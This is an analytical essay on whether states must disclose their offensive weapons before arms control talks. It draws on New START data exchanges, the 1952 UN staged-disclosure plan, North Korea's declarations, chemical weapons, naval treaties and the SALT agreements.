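# Disclosure of offensive capabilities as a precondition for arms control negotiation

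## What disclosure means in arms control

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin define arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less violent if it comes, or cheaper to prepare for (quoted in Egel and Vaynman 2021, *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*). In practice, it usually means a limit, such as a cap on missiles or warship tonnage, or a ban on a certain kind of test. Limits require counting, but states routinely hide how much they have.

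Suppose two rivals both want to limit a weapon that neither admits to having. Neither can propose a ceiling of fifty without hinting at whether it owns forty or four hundred. They have to work out what each must tell the other before talks can start, and what can wait until they have agreed on something.

Disclosure means telling another party something about one's own weapons that they could not otherwise be sure of. If a rival's satellites have already photographed a missile silo, revealing the silo's position discloses very little, but revealing how many warheads its missile carries discloses much more. A declaration is a formal statement of a party's weapons or facilities, made for the purpose of an agreement. The disclosures at issue concern offensive capabilities, meaning any weapon, tool or system that can attack an opponent, together with the knowledge needed to use it.

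### Five levels of disclosure

What a state gives away depends on how detailed its disclosure is. A force of long-range nuclear missiles can illustrate five levels of detail. Most of the examples below come from New START, a treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010 and that expired in February 2026, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026).

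The least a state can disclose is that a capability exists. A government that admits to having intercontinental missiles tells its rival that the rival's cities are in range, and gives both states something to negotiate over, without revealing how many missiles it has. This admission gives away little because flight tests are hard to hide, but admitting to a weapon that nobody has seen can give away a great deal, since the rival then knows that there is something to look for.

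A state can also disclose its doctrine, the conditions under which it would use the weapon. China has a no-first-use policy, and *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) argues that this makes its leaders less likely to knowingly risk a nuclear crisis. Russia loosened its doctrine in 2024. *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026), from the Vietnamese news site Soha, reports that Moscow may now treat aggression by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear power backs it. Governments usually disclose their doctrine readily because they want rivals to hear it. But doctrine is a poor basis for an arms limit because inspectors cannot verify a state's intentions.

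Total numbers are more useful to a negotiator. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting* gives the first totals under New START, from February 2011: 1,800 warheads on 882 deployed missiles and bombers for the United States, and 1,537 warheads on 521 for Russia. From these figures, a rival can work out that the United States had about two warheads for each deployed missile or bomber and Russia had about three. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) notes that voluntary reports can allow unintended inferences of this sort. The totals also show which side would have to make cuts. The treaty allowed 1,550 warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia was already under both ceilings, while the United States had to cut 250 warheads and 182 deployed missiles and bombers.

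A state can be open about its weapons and still refuse to disclose even how many it has. Soha also reports that President Emmanuel Macron announced in March 2026 that France would no longer publish the size of its arsenal, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute puts at nearly 300 warheads. Nobody doubts that the French weapons exist, and Macron has talked openly about how France might deploy them.

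An itemised list with locations discloses much more. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* describes the database that the two sides shared. It listed missiles, launchers and warheads base by base, gave every missile and bomber an identifying number, and recorded the coordinates of silos to the nearest minute. A minute of latitude is about 1.85 kilometres, so the entry identified a silo without giving a precise aim point, and satellites could find silos anyway. Disclosing locations is riskier for mobile missiles, because their safety depends on the rival not knowing where they are. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, the United States wanted to ban them in the 1980s because it could not locate or target them in a war. A list that assigns mobile launchers to bases still leaves out where they would go in a crisis.

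The last level is how the weapon works. New START required each side to share technical data on its missiles and to exhibit new types so the other side could measure them. In the 1991 START treaty, the parties had also agreed not to encrypt telemetry, the data a missile broadcasts during a test flight. Negotiators did not extend disclosure to the warhead's design. New START used "warhead" as a counting unit, and inspectors counted the cone-shaped reentry vehicles on a missile without learning how the device inside one worked. The two sides also kept inspectors out of shipyards, where they could not adequately protect sensitive equipment during an inspection, by listing a submarine under overhaul at its home base.

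### When states disclose, and to whom

Very little of this disclosure has to happen before talks start. Weisiger argues that at that point the two governments need to be open in principle to a deal, though each has reason to avoid looking too eager, since the other side could then demand political concessions. When Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev set out their goals for New START in April 2009, they named strategic offensive arms as the subject and promised effective verification. They also agreed to seek levels below those in the Moscow Treaty, their countries' 2002 warhead agreement, but did not say how far below. By July they had announced ranges of 500 to 1,100 delivery vehicles and 1,500 to 1,675 warheads. They could probably be so specific because 15 years of data and inspections under START had given each side a good count of the other's force.

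Talks that included China would have no such record to draw on, since China belonged to neither treaty. Donald Trump wants a three-way agreement, but Beijing resists, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. When Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

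Once negotiations begin, disclosure can be informal and piecemeal. During the New START talks, Russia stated that it had no mobile training launchers, so the drafters did not define the term. Its delegation also explained that different versions of its mobile launchers would have visible distinguishing features. Even small disclosures like these carry some risk, because rivals negotiate for advantage as well as for peace. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes how states try to write limits that bind the adversary more tightly than themselves, and a fact that one side discloses early may help the other do so.

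The treaty text can contain figures, or only the headings under which figures will follow. A memorandum that accompanied START fixed how many warheads each existing type of missile would count for. The text of New START set ceilings and categories, and most of the data came afterwards, on this timetable:

| Deadline under New START | What each side gave the other |
|---|---|
| 45 days after signature | Diagrams of the sites open to inspection |
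| 45 days after entry into force | The full initial database, with photographs |
| 48 hours before a solid-fuelled missile left the factory | Notice of its departure |
| 5 days after a change in the data | Notice of the change |
| 30 days after the end of each six-month period | An updated database, including warhead numbers |

START had a similar five-day rule. Under the State Department's *Notification Protocol*, a notice of change had to include the location of the items and the date. The rivals therefore handed over nearly all the itemised detail after they had signed. This counts against the idea that full disclosure must precede an agreement, although New START is a favourable case for that argument because much of the disclosure had already taken place under the older treaty.

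Most of this information went only to the rival. In *New START Data Exchange*, Kristensen quotes an American official as saying that all the exchanges were classified. Under START, Washington would release the detailed memorandum on request, but Kristensen later wrote that the United States accepted Russia's demand during the New START negotiations that it stop releasing Russian data. The public got totals, but the number of delivery vehicles at each location became secret, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New START Aggregate Numbers Released*. Kristensen thought this was a mistake because other nuclear states would be harder to draw into arms control if the two largest powers became more secretive.

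A government may fear its own public more than its rival. Egel and Vaynman write that early in the Cold War, Soviet leaders worried about American military threats, but also believed that transparency to Western audiences would create doubt at home about the authority of the Soviet system. Negotiators also cannot always avoid disclosure to a legislature. The American government had to submit New START to the Senate, which could hardly judge the treaty without knowing what it covered. Governments can instead tell a trusted outsider, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites on behalf of many states. All the parties then have to believe that the outsider can both catch violations and keep secrets.

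### Disclosure and verification

Disclosure is a statement, and verification is checking whether it is true. Under New START, each side declared its total of deployed warheads, and nobody counted them all. Ten times a year, inspectors could visit a base, receive a list of how many warheads each missile there carried, and check one missile at random against it. Suppose that one missile in ten carried an extra, undeclared warhead. One random check would detect the cheating 10 percent of the time, and ten independent checks would detect it at least once about 65 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). That is a fair deterrent for little access. It depends on the list, because without a declared number inspectors have nothing to compare their count with.

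States can also disclose with almost no verification. In the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States and Russia limited deployed strategic warheads without agreeing on which warheads counted as deployed. The United States counted bomber weapons stored at bomber bases, while Russia counted no bomber weapons. Each had to report its total only once, at the end of 2012.

The Moscow Treaty lacked a baseline, the agreed account of what each side holds at the start, from which the parties count limits or cuts. Exchanging data does not produce a baseline by itself. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, including a figure in the initial exchange did not mean that the other party agreed with it. Each side still had to check the figures against what it could find out.

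A state can monitor another's weapons in two ways. Unilateral monitoring means watching the other side without its help, through satellites, interception or spies. Treaties call the lawful technical part of this "national technical means". Cooperative monitoring means watching with the other side's help, through inspections, sensors or data exchange. In real treaties the two overlap. Under START, each party gathered most of its information with its own satellites and remote sensors, and a ban on encrypting telemetry kept some of that information readable. New START required 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory, which helped each side track the other's missiles from space. A government can also show data from cooperative monitoring to allies and adversaries without exposing its own intelligence sources.

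Unilateral monitoring can fail badly. Iraq hid the extent of its nuclear programme from the United States before the 1991 Gulf War and concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years afterwards. Coe and Vaynman recount that the hidden parts came to light only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected during a family quarrel.

The same two scholars sort agreements by the monitoring they need. A closed deal relies on unilateral monitoring alone, as the American–Soviet SALT agreement of 1972 did. An open deal relies on cooperative monitoring, which creates what they call the transparency–security trade-off. Information that proves compliance can also help the other side attack or out-arm the party that provides it.

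New START was an open deal, and its last years show what a government loses when cooperation stops. After Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, the United States withheld its half-yearly data, notifications and test telemetry, and suspended inspections, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*. In January 2025 the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) could give no details of Russia's totals because Russia had not provided the data. American satellites still passed over Russian silos, and intelligence agencies presumably had their estimates, but they no longer had a Russian declaration to check those estimates against.

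### Software flaws as weapons

A government can publish the number and range of its missiles without affecting how well they fly, but this kind of openness would ruin some other weapons. Some software flaws let an outsider make a computer do what its owner never allowed, such as copying files or shutting down a pump. A flaw that the software's maker does not know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Whoever finds one can write code that uses it to break into machines running the software, and the owners of those machines have no fix to install. Knowledge of the flaw is the core of the weapon, and the same knowledge would let a defender fix the flaw.

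A state gives away little by admitting that it holds zero-days, and perhaps little by saying how many. An itemised list reveals much more. Where a list of missiles would give the base or silo that holds each one, a list of zero-days would name the product that contains each flaw, and a rival could set engineers to search that product for it. If the state also explains how the flaw works, the maker can repair it, and the weapon fails against every machine that installs the repair.

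Unilateral monitoring does not help much either. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit in a closed deal than cyber weapons of similar impact, because warships are large physical objects that observers can easily tell from civilian ships. Satellites can count warships in a harbour but cannot count the software flaws a state knows about.

People who think about arms control have taken three views of disclosure. One is that disclosure must come first, because rivals cannot agree on limits or cuts without knowing what each of them has. Another is that secretive parties can still agree on limits if each can see enough of the other's weapons for itself. The third is that some offensive capabilities must stay secret, even if that means having no treaty.

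## The view that disclosure must come first

In November 1951, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman proposed that every major military power let foreign inspectors count its weapons. He argued in *Radio and Television Report to the American People on International Arms Reduction* (1951) that no responsible government could cut its defences without knowing where the cut would leave it relative to other countries. He called an inventory "the first essential, on which all else depends".

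One argument for disclosing first is that a percentage cut needs a baseline that has been checked. Suppose two countries agree to cut their tanks by a third. One of them owns 3,000 tanks but claims to own 4,500. The agreement lets it keep 3,000, so it scraps nothing, and inspectors who arrive after the cut find the number they expect. They could have caught the false claim only by checking the 4,500 at the start.

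Secrecy also leads rivals to assume the worst. In the late 1950s American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. By September 1961 the estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 launchers, but the United States had already committed to building hundreds of missiles. An honest Soviet count might have slowed that build-up, but Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the overestimate because the Soviet Union was weak and could gain from looking strong.

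Supporters also expect openness from one side to encourage openness from the other. Truman proposed that countries disclose their least vital information first, so that each completed step would build confidence for the next. The next day his secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told the United Nations General Assembly, in the speech recorded as *United States of America*, that the United States would not move from one stage to the next without evidence of good faith.

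Acheson called disclosure "a necessary pre-condition for the balanced reduction of armaments". This was a condition for cuts, but he expected governments to work out limits while the inventory was under way. In the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), Ambassador Benjamin Cohen describes a complete and approved disclosure system as a prerequisite for any successful disarmament. But John Hickerson, who ran the department's UN bureau, told the same meeting that governments could work on the rest of the programme before they had approved a disclosure system. The law professor Jack Goldsmith later made a similar argument about cyber weapons.

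### The Western plan of 1951–52

Truman made his proposal jointly with Britain and France. Since 1949 the United States had supported a single UN census that left out atomic weapons. The new plan included them. It also made the count continuous, because a single count soon goes out of date. In an outline attached to Hickerson's *Regulation of Armed Forces and Armaments*, American and British officials accepted that the United States would in due course have to disclose its atomic weapons.

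The General Assembly's political committee approved the plan by 44 votes to 5, with 10 abstentions, according to the State Department's *First Progress Report on NSC 112* (1952). The Soviet bloc cast all five votes against. The full Assembly adopted the plan on 11 January 1952 as resolution 502 (VI), which created a Disarmament Commission of the Security Council's members and Canada. Meyers writes in *Status Report on the Work of the Disarmament Commission* that the commission was to consider disclosure and verification "as a first task".

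On 5 April the United States gave the commission a paper, numbered DC/C.2/1, that divided disclosure into five stages:

| Stage | What each country would have revealed |
|---|---|
| 1 | The overall strength of its armed forces and armaments, in outline |
| 2 | The detailed organisation of its forces, and the plants and basic materials behind its arms production |
| 3 | Its conventional weapons in detail, its fissile material (the explosive ingredient of atomic bombs), and the plants that made them |
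| 4 | The plants that made "novel" weapons, including atomic ones |
| 5 | The novel weapons themselves, including atomic bombs |

The first stage would have shown a rival roughly how large an army it faced. The United Nations' *Political and Security Questions* reports that the American delegate had said early disclosures could include police, paramilitary forces and organised reserves, so that a government could not hide soldiers by giving them another name. The second stage would have shown how those forces fitted together and how quickly industry could supply them in a long war.

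By the third stage, a rival could have estimated the number of atomic bombs without seeing one. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, so a declared stock of 600 kilograms would have implied at most about a hundred bombs of that design. The last two stages would have replaced this estimate with facts. A letter from the Atomic Energy Commission (1952), the agency that ran the American bomb programme, describes these stages as officials were drafting them. The fourth would cover the design, operation, and past and present output of the weapon plants, and the fifth would cover the location, numbers and types of the weapons on hand. The agency had asked for this split because the draft it was commenting on put the plants and the bombs in a single stage.

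The American delegate thought verification mattered more than disclosure, because nobody could rely on a country's unverified statements. But the Atomic Energy Commission warned that technical methods alone could give less and less assurance that a country had reported all its fissile material, because both powers had already made so much. An error of 5 percent on 600 kilograms of plutonium would hide enough for five bombs. The inventory that everything else was supposed to depend on would therefore have been least certain about nuclear weapons, the ones that mattered most.

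### The Soviet objection

Andrei Vyshinsky, the Soviet foreign minister, replied on the day Acheson spoke. According to the United Nations' *336th Plenary Meeting* (1951), he told the Assembly that he had laughed so much after reading Truman's speech that he could not sleep. He said that taking stock of boots, greatcoats and rifles was useful but hardly a task for the United Nations in the struggle for peace, and that the plan did nothing to prohibit the atomic bomb. Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, complained in the speech recorded as *United Kingdom* that Moscow had denounced the proposals within a few hours instead of considering them on their merits.

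Moscow accepted disclosure, but only after a decision to disarm. Its amendments asked the Assembly to declare an unconditional ban on atomic weapons and to recommend that the five great powers cut their forces by a third within a year. Governments would hand over complete information on all their weapons, including atomic bombs, within a month of those decisions. The cut would be measured from the forces each country had on the day of the decision, so the Soviet plan needed a baseline too. The plan was also weak on checking. According to Meyers, an American official, Moscow would disclose only official data and would not let inspectors interfere in a country's domestic affairs, which left plenty of room for the trick with the tanks.

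Two years later the Soviet bloc was still arguing against putting disclosure first. In the United Nations' *Regulation, limitation and balanced reduction of all armed forces and all armaments* (1953), the Ukrainian delegate, Baranovsky, argued that resolution 502 was a bad start because it concentrated on disclosure. He said this served an American and NATO desire to collect data on other countries' forces while putting off reductions indefinitely. His Byelorussian colleague, Kiselyov, added that the United States would learn everything about other countries' armaments and reveal nothing about its atomic stockpile.

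The order of the stages gives this objection some force. The Soviet Union's main strength was its very large army, which it would have disclosed at the beginning. The United States was ahead in atomic bombs, which were not to be disclosed until the end. If the process had broken down after the second stage, Washington would have gained a good account of Soviet forces and kept its own most important secret. Egypt, which was outside the Soviet bloc, also thought the Western plan did not address atomic weapons directly enough.

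The American delegate replied that it made sense to begin where the danger to national security was smallest, so that confidence could grow. To answer the charge that the stages were a trick, he suggested that the commission could decide administratively when to move to the next stage, so that no country controlled the decision. That would have been a real safeguard, but the Atomic Energy Commission felt "very strongly" that there was a compelling need for complete agreement on international control of atomic energy before the third, fourth and fifth stages began, and was privately pressing for this. Moscow had already refused the UN control plan, which included international ownership of important atomic plants. On the agency's terms, the Soviet Union would have had to disclose its army and then accept that plan before it learned anything about American bombs.

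Officials also saw uses for the proposal other than getting a treaty. NSC 112, the policy paper behind it, said that staged disclosure would benefit the United States if Moscow accepted it and would have propaganda value if Moscow refused. Acheson cited this passage when he told the National Security Council that he intended to keep the new commission focused on disclosure. By late January 1952, officials had drafted the Psychological Strategy Board's *Effectiveness of the US-UK-French Disarmament Proposal in the United Nations* (1952), an assessment of the proposal's psychological effect. This does not prove the offer was insincere. Paul Nitze, who led the State Department's policy planning, told the consultants in May that his colleagues had deliberately kept obvious propaganda out of the proposal because the government would have to live with it for a long time.

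Baranovsky exaggerated when he said that the West had restricted the commission to disclosure. The documents he cited, DC/10 and DC/12, were Western proposals for ceilings on armed forces. The first suggested between 1 million and 1.5 million troops each for the United States, the Soviet Union and China. These proposals also create a difficulty for the Western case, because inspectors checking a ceiling need to know how many troops a country has after reductions, and the number it had before matters much less. A government will still want to know how much each side would have to cut, but a good estimate may be enough for that.

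Neither side gave way, and the Soviet Union rejected the Western proposals in August 1952. The United States tested its first hydrogen device that November, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1953. At the May meeting with the consultants, the engineer Vannevar Bush had suggested an agreement that needed no inventory. Each country would promise not to test a hydrogen bomb, and the United States would check Soviet compliance without sending anyone into Soviet territory.

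### North Korea's lists

In October 2007 North Korea promised the other members of the six-party talks (China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States) a "complete and correct" declaration of all its nuclear programmes by the end of the year. It delivered one to China, which chaired the talks, in June 2008. A few weeks earlier it had given American officials about 18,000 pages of operating records from its nuclear complex at Yongbyon.

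Press reports put the plutonium North Korea declared at between 30 and 40 kilograms. The declaration did not include the number of bombs the country had. In a separate document, North Korea acknowledged American suspicions about uranium enrichment and nuclear help to Syria without confirming them. Washington lifted some sanctions in return and, in October, took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The talks broke down in December because the parties could not agree on how inspectors would check the declaration, particularly whether they could take samples. Two years later, North Korean officials showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall at Yongbyon that they said held 2,000 uranium centrifuges.

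The declaration therefore failed as a baseline. It covered the programme outsiders already knew most about and left out the one they most needed to hear about. However, a limit on a known site could go ahead without a full declaration. Technicians began disabling the plutonium plants at Yongbyon months before North Korea declared anything, and by the summer of 2008 they had completed most of the agreed steps.

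The United States asked for a full list again after Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un met in Singapore in June 2018, but it soon became flexible about the timing. Vice President Mike Pence said in November that North Korea need not provide a list before a second summit, and in January 2019 the American envoy, Stephen Biegun, said only that Washington would have to get a comprehensive declaration "at some point". At the Hanoi summit that February, Trump gave Kim a paper that again called for a full declaration, along with the surrender of the weapons. The summit collapsed, mainly because the two leaders could not agree on how much of the programme North Korea would give up in exchange for sanctions relief.

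According to commentators in Seoul and Washington, Pyongyang objected that a list of its nuclear sites would also be a list of targets. North Korea and the United States had never signed a peace treaty, and North Korea's arsenal was small enough for a surprise attack to threaten most of it. Russia and the United States could give each other the coordinates of their missile silos under New START because each also had submarines at sea, whose positions stayed secret. North Korea had no such reserve, and its best protection was that other countries did not know where all its weapons were.

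A truthful declaration also risked being disbelieved. If North Korea had truthfully declared 20 warheads while American analysts believed it had 60, Washington might have concluded that North Korea was lying, much as it had disbelieved Iraq's declarations before the 2003 war. A government in this position could disclose totals first and locations later, following the logic of the 1952 stages, or it could deposit a sealed list for the other side to open only after an agreement.

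### Whether candour is returned

Chemical weapons provide the best evidence that one side's openness can lead the other to be open too. In April 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union had stopped making them. That October Soviet officers showed foreign diplomats their standard chemical munitions at Shikhany, a military site on the Volga, and in November Soviet experts visited an American chemical weapons depot at Tooele in Utah. In December the Soviet government said its stockpile held no more than 50,000 tonnes of poisonous agent.

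The United States reciprocated more slowly, mostly in private, and only as part of a negotiation that both leaders wanted to succeed. In September 1989 the two governments agreed to exchange data on their stockpiles confidentially and to visit each other's sites. In June 1990 they agreed to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each, although that agreement never took effect. The US government did not publish an official total for its stockpile, about 30,000 tons, until 1996. The same improvement in relations probably explains both the disclosures and the deal, so it is hard to say how much the disclosures contributed to the deal.

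Soviet disclosure was also incomplete. While its diplomats were giving out stockpile totals, the Soviet Union was secretly developing a new family of nerve agents, later known as novichok. The outside world learned of them in 1992 from Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme. A declaration of existing stocks can be roughly accurate and still omit weapons under development.

Other governments were slow to follow the two superpowers, and for India, Egypt and North Korea the legal duty to declare mattered more than the superpowers' example. India had denied having chemical weapons, and declared a stockpile in 1997 only after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, the global ban that requires members to declare their stockpiles. Egypt and North Korea have not joined the convention and have declared nothing.

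The United States tried to lead by example on nuclear weapons in May 2010, when it announced that it had 5,113 warheads in its stockpile as of the previous September, not counting retired ones awaiting dismantling. Britain followed within weeks, saying it would have no more than 225. France had already said in 2008 that it had fewer than 300. Russia and China gave no totals in return. In 2014, the United States briefed Chinese officials on its approach to cyber warfare, and they told it little in return.

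The 2010 announcement was a weak test in that Moscow and Beijing learned very little from the official figure. Independent analysts had already estimated the American stockpile at about 5,100 warheads. A more revealing disclosure might have drawn more in return, but the United States would also have lost more if it had not.

American disclosure then varied by administration. The Trump administration published a stockpile total of 3,822 warheads in 2018 and refused to release one the following year. The Biden administration resumed disclosure in 2021 with a total of 3,750 and, after another gap, reported in July 2024 that the stockpile had been 3,748 in September 2023. That is the last American total known to be public. In 2021 Britain raised its warhead ceiling to 260 and stopped publishing the number of warheads it keeps available for use. France has now stopped publishing its total. Russia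 and China still publish none, and now that New START has ended, no treaty requires Russia and the United States to exchange even their deployed numbers.

China has long argued that countries with much larger arsenals should be more open than it is, because secrecy helps protect a small force from attack. An American announcement does not make secrecy any less useful to China, which may even learn from the announcement how much it still needs to hide.

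## The view that secretive parties can still agree on limits

Vannevar Bush could suggest a test ban without an inventory because instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect an explosion as large as a hydrogen bomb's. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union applied the same principle in a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each side could detect them from a distance. Underground tests can be hard to tell from earthquakes. According to the online appendix by Coe and Vaynman, the United States wanted more inspections to settle doubtful cases than the Soviet Union would accept, so the treaty did not ban underground tests.

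People who think secretive states can agree on limits conclude from cases like this that a government has to know what its rival has, but doesn't have to learn it from the rival. If satellites, spies or newspapers supply a good enough count, the two sides can set a limit without either disclosing what it has. A government is also likely to trust a count it has made itself, which avoids North Korea's problem that Washington might disbelieve even a truthful list. However, negotiators can limit only what outsiders can see, which may not be what worries them most.

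### Warships

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited their capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. No new ship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The treaty also capped each navy's total tonnage at 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The London treaty of 1930 added limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the three largest navies. Neither treaty provided for inspections.

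The British Admiralty thought inspections were unnecessary. In assessments from 1921 and 1932 that Coe and Vaynman quote, it expected to hear "from one source or another" about any battleship or submarine under construction. It saw "no real doubt as to the facts" about how many ships a country had or how large their guns were. A ship slightly over its permitted tonnage might escape notice, but the Admiralty thought a large excess would soon become obvious. American and French officials largely agreed. Shipyards built battleships over several years, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could follow the work. A rival that learned of a ship in the first year of construction still had time to start building its own.

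The treaties still required some declarations. The Washington treaty named the ships each navy could keep, and a country that laid down a replacement had to tell the others the date and the ship's planned displacement. Foreign navies would have learned of the ship anyway, but its displacement was harder to judge from outside, and some governments cheated on it. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put into Gibraltar for repairs, and the British found that she was well over the 10,000-ton limit for cruisers.

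The Admiralty had expected small violations of that kind, but it was too confident about guns. After Japan left the treaty system at the end of 1936, it built the battleship *Yamato* behind screens. The ship displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns, but American intelligence believed for most of the war that the guns were 16-inch. Japan was no longer breaking a treaty, but the case shows that a determined government could hide a ship's power even when it could not hide its construction.

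Still, the treaties held down competition in large warships until the mid-1930s. The same governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none, largely because outsiders could not judge how quickly a country could turn civilians and civilian aircraft to military use.

### Missile silos and submarines

In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels, with inspections on each other's territory. Moscow refused the inspections. American officials were privately uneasy about them too, since a Soviet inspector who examined a reentry vehicle might learn about the warhead or the devices that helped it get past missile defences. But they concluded that they could not check Soviet compliance without inspections, so a deal was impossible.

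Eight years later Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. It combined a treaty on missile defences with a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, and neither part required inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites, which by then allowed the United States to count Soviet launchers reliably.

Analysts could count launchers in satellite photographs because launchers took so long to build. A missile silo is a deep concrete shaft that took many months, heavy machinery and new roads to complete, and satellites photographed the site repeatedly during that time. The Soviet Union built its missile submarines at a few known shipyards, where analysts could measure a hull and count the hatches over its missile tubes. They did not need to find the submarine again at sea because they had already counted it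 at the yard.

Satellites could not reliably count missiles, which might be in a silo, a warehouse or a factory. The negotiators of SALT I therefore capped silos and submarines instead of missiles, which had been the focus of the 1964 proposal.

Better satellites made it easier to check a limit, but the second attempt probably also succeeded because the Soviet Union had caught up in missiles and both governments now had a reason to want one. American satellites had been returning photographs of Soviet territory since 1960, four years before the freeze proposal. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union well behind in numbers. It then built missiles quickly, and by the time of SALT I the two forces were roughly equal. According to the US Department of Defense's *SALT II*, an official history of the talks, the Nixon administration decided to negotiate on the basis of this parity.

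The Interim Agreement did not state how many land-based missile launchers either side had. Instead, the two governments promised not to start building any more fixed launchers after 1 July 1972. The figure usually given for the Soviet Union, 1,618, was an American estimate that included silos still under construction. American analysts checked the promise by looking for new excavations, which did not require Moscow to confirm the total.

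Under the submarine rules, the Soviet Union could have up to 950 launchers on 62 modern submarines, but for every launcher above 740 it had to retire an older one. Both sides therefore had to accept 740 as the starting point. A freeze needs no such baseline if observers can spot anything new.

In *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*, Savranskaya and Welch transcribe a 1994 conference at which Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington from 1962 to 1986, said that the Soviet side had never mentioned a figure for its own nuclear arms in the whole history of the talks. He said it waited for the Americans to offer one, then accepted it or sometimes adjusted it slightly. "All the numbers were American," he said, and so were the names of the weapons.

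The Soviet diplomats could not have disclosed much even if they had wanted to. Dobrynin told the conference that he and his colleagues in the Foreign Ministry learned what they knew about nuclear war from American sources. He did not know how powerful Soviet missiles were or what the military's doctrine was. Another Soviet participant recalled, in a transcript from the National Security Archive, that nobody taught the Foreign Ministry about military matters. He had to ask officers he knew personally, and they asked him not to name them.

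Dobrynin was speaking from memory about two decades of negotiations, and "never once" was an exaggeration, since the Soviet Union formally declared its numbers in 1979. His account also describes some disclosure, because a Soviet delegate who corrected or accepted an American figure gave the Americans some evidence about whether it was right. But this revealed much less than an inventory would have, and it came after the Americans had shown what they already knew.

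SALT I also depended on a little cooperation, although neither government had to show the other anything. Both promised not to interfere with each other's satellites and other technical means of monitoring, and not to deliberately conceal their forces in ways that would defeat that monitoring.

SALT I limited launchers, but not warheads or MIRVs, which are multiple warheads that one missile can send to separate targets. Both countries were interested in MIRVs, and a satellite photograph of a silo does not show whether the missile inside carries one warhead or several. The United States eventually put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles, for a total of 1,650, without breaking any ceiling. According to the US Department of Defense history, allowing MIRVs and modernisation made the arms race worse. A missile with many warheads could destroy several enemy missiles in their silos,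 which gave an advantage to whichever side fired first.

An American involved in the talks told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that the United States could have verified a ban on MIRVs by banning test flights. Each side could observe the other's missile tests from outside, and an untested MIRV was not much use. Although the United States had already tested MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not, he said senior Soviet officials had told him they believed their government would have agreed. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, thought Moscow was not ready for such a ban, and the negotiators never tested the question. Still, secretive rivals may be able to limit a weapon they keep hidden if part of its development, such as flight testing, is visible from outside.

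### The SALT II data base

The next agreement, SALT II, set equal ceilings and required cuts. Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed it in Vienna on 18 June 1979, along with a memorandum setting out an agreed count of each side's forces as of 1 November 1978. Each delegation also signed a statement of its own forces on the day of signature. FAS (1979), the Federation of American Scientists, reproduces the figures, from which the totals in the last row follow:

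| Weapons | US, agreed for Nov 1978 | USSR, agreed for Nov 1978 | US, declared June 1979 | USSR, declared June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers of land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Of these, for missiles with MIRVs | 550 | 576 | 550 | 608 |
| Launchers on submarines | 656 | 950 | 656 | 950 |
| Of these, for missiles with MIRVs | 496 | 128 | 496 | 144 |
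| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 | 573 | 156 |
| All launchers and bombers | 2,284 | 2,504 | 2,283 | 2,504 |

The memorandum had ten categories. The table omits fixed land-based launchers, whose numbers were the same as those in the first row, and bombers or missiles of kinds that neither side yet had in any number. The only change in the omitted categories was that by June 1979 the United States had three bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles.

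The ceilings suggest why the negotiators wanted an agreed count. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, as published by The American Presidency Project, limited each side to 2,400 launchers and bombers at first and 2,250 from the start of 1981. On the figures above, the Soviet Union would have had to give up 254 and the United States 33. If Moscow had believed it had only 2,400, it would have expected to give up 150, and the Americans would have accused it of cheating on the other 104.

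Washington probably learned little from the Soviet figures. The United States had been counting the same silos and submarines by satellite for years, and was unlikely to sign an agreed table that contradicted its own count. The data base was useful mainly because it showed that the two sides were applying the treaty's definitions the same way.

Those definitions also relied on what outsiders could observe. Under a counting rule in the text at FAS, once a country had developed and tested a type of intercontinental missile launcher, every launcher of that type counted, except those used for tests and training. A similar rule for MIRVs counted every missile of a type that had flown with them. A side could not escape the limit by claiming that a particular missile carried only one warhead, and the other side did not have to look inside the missile to check.

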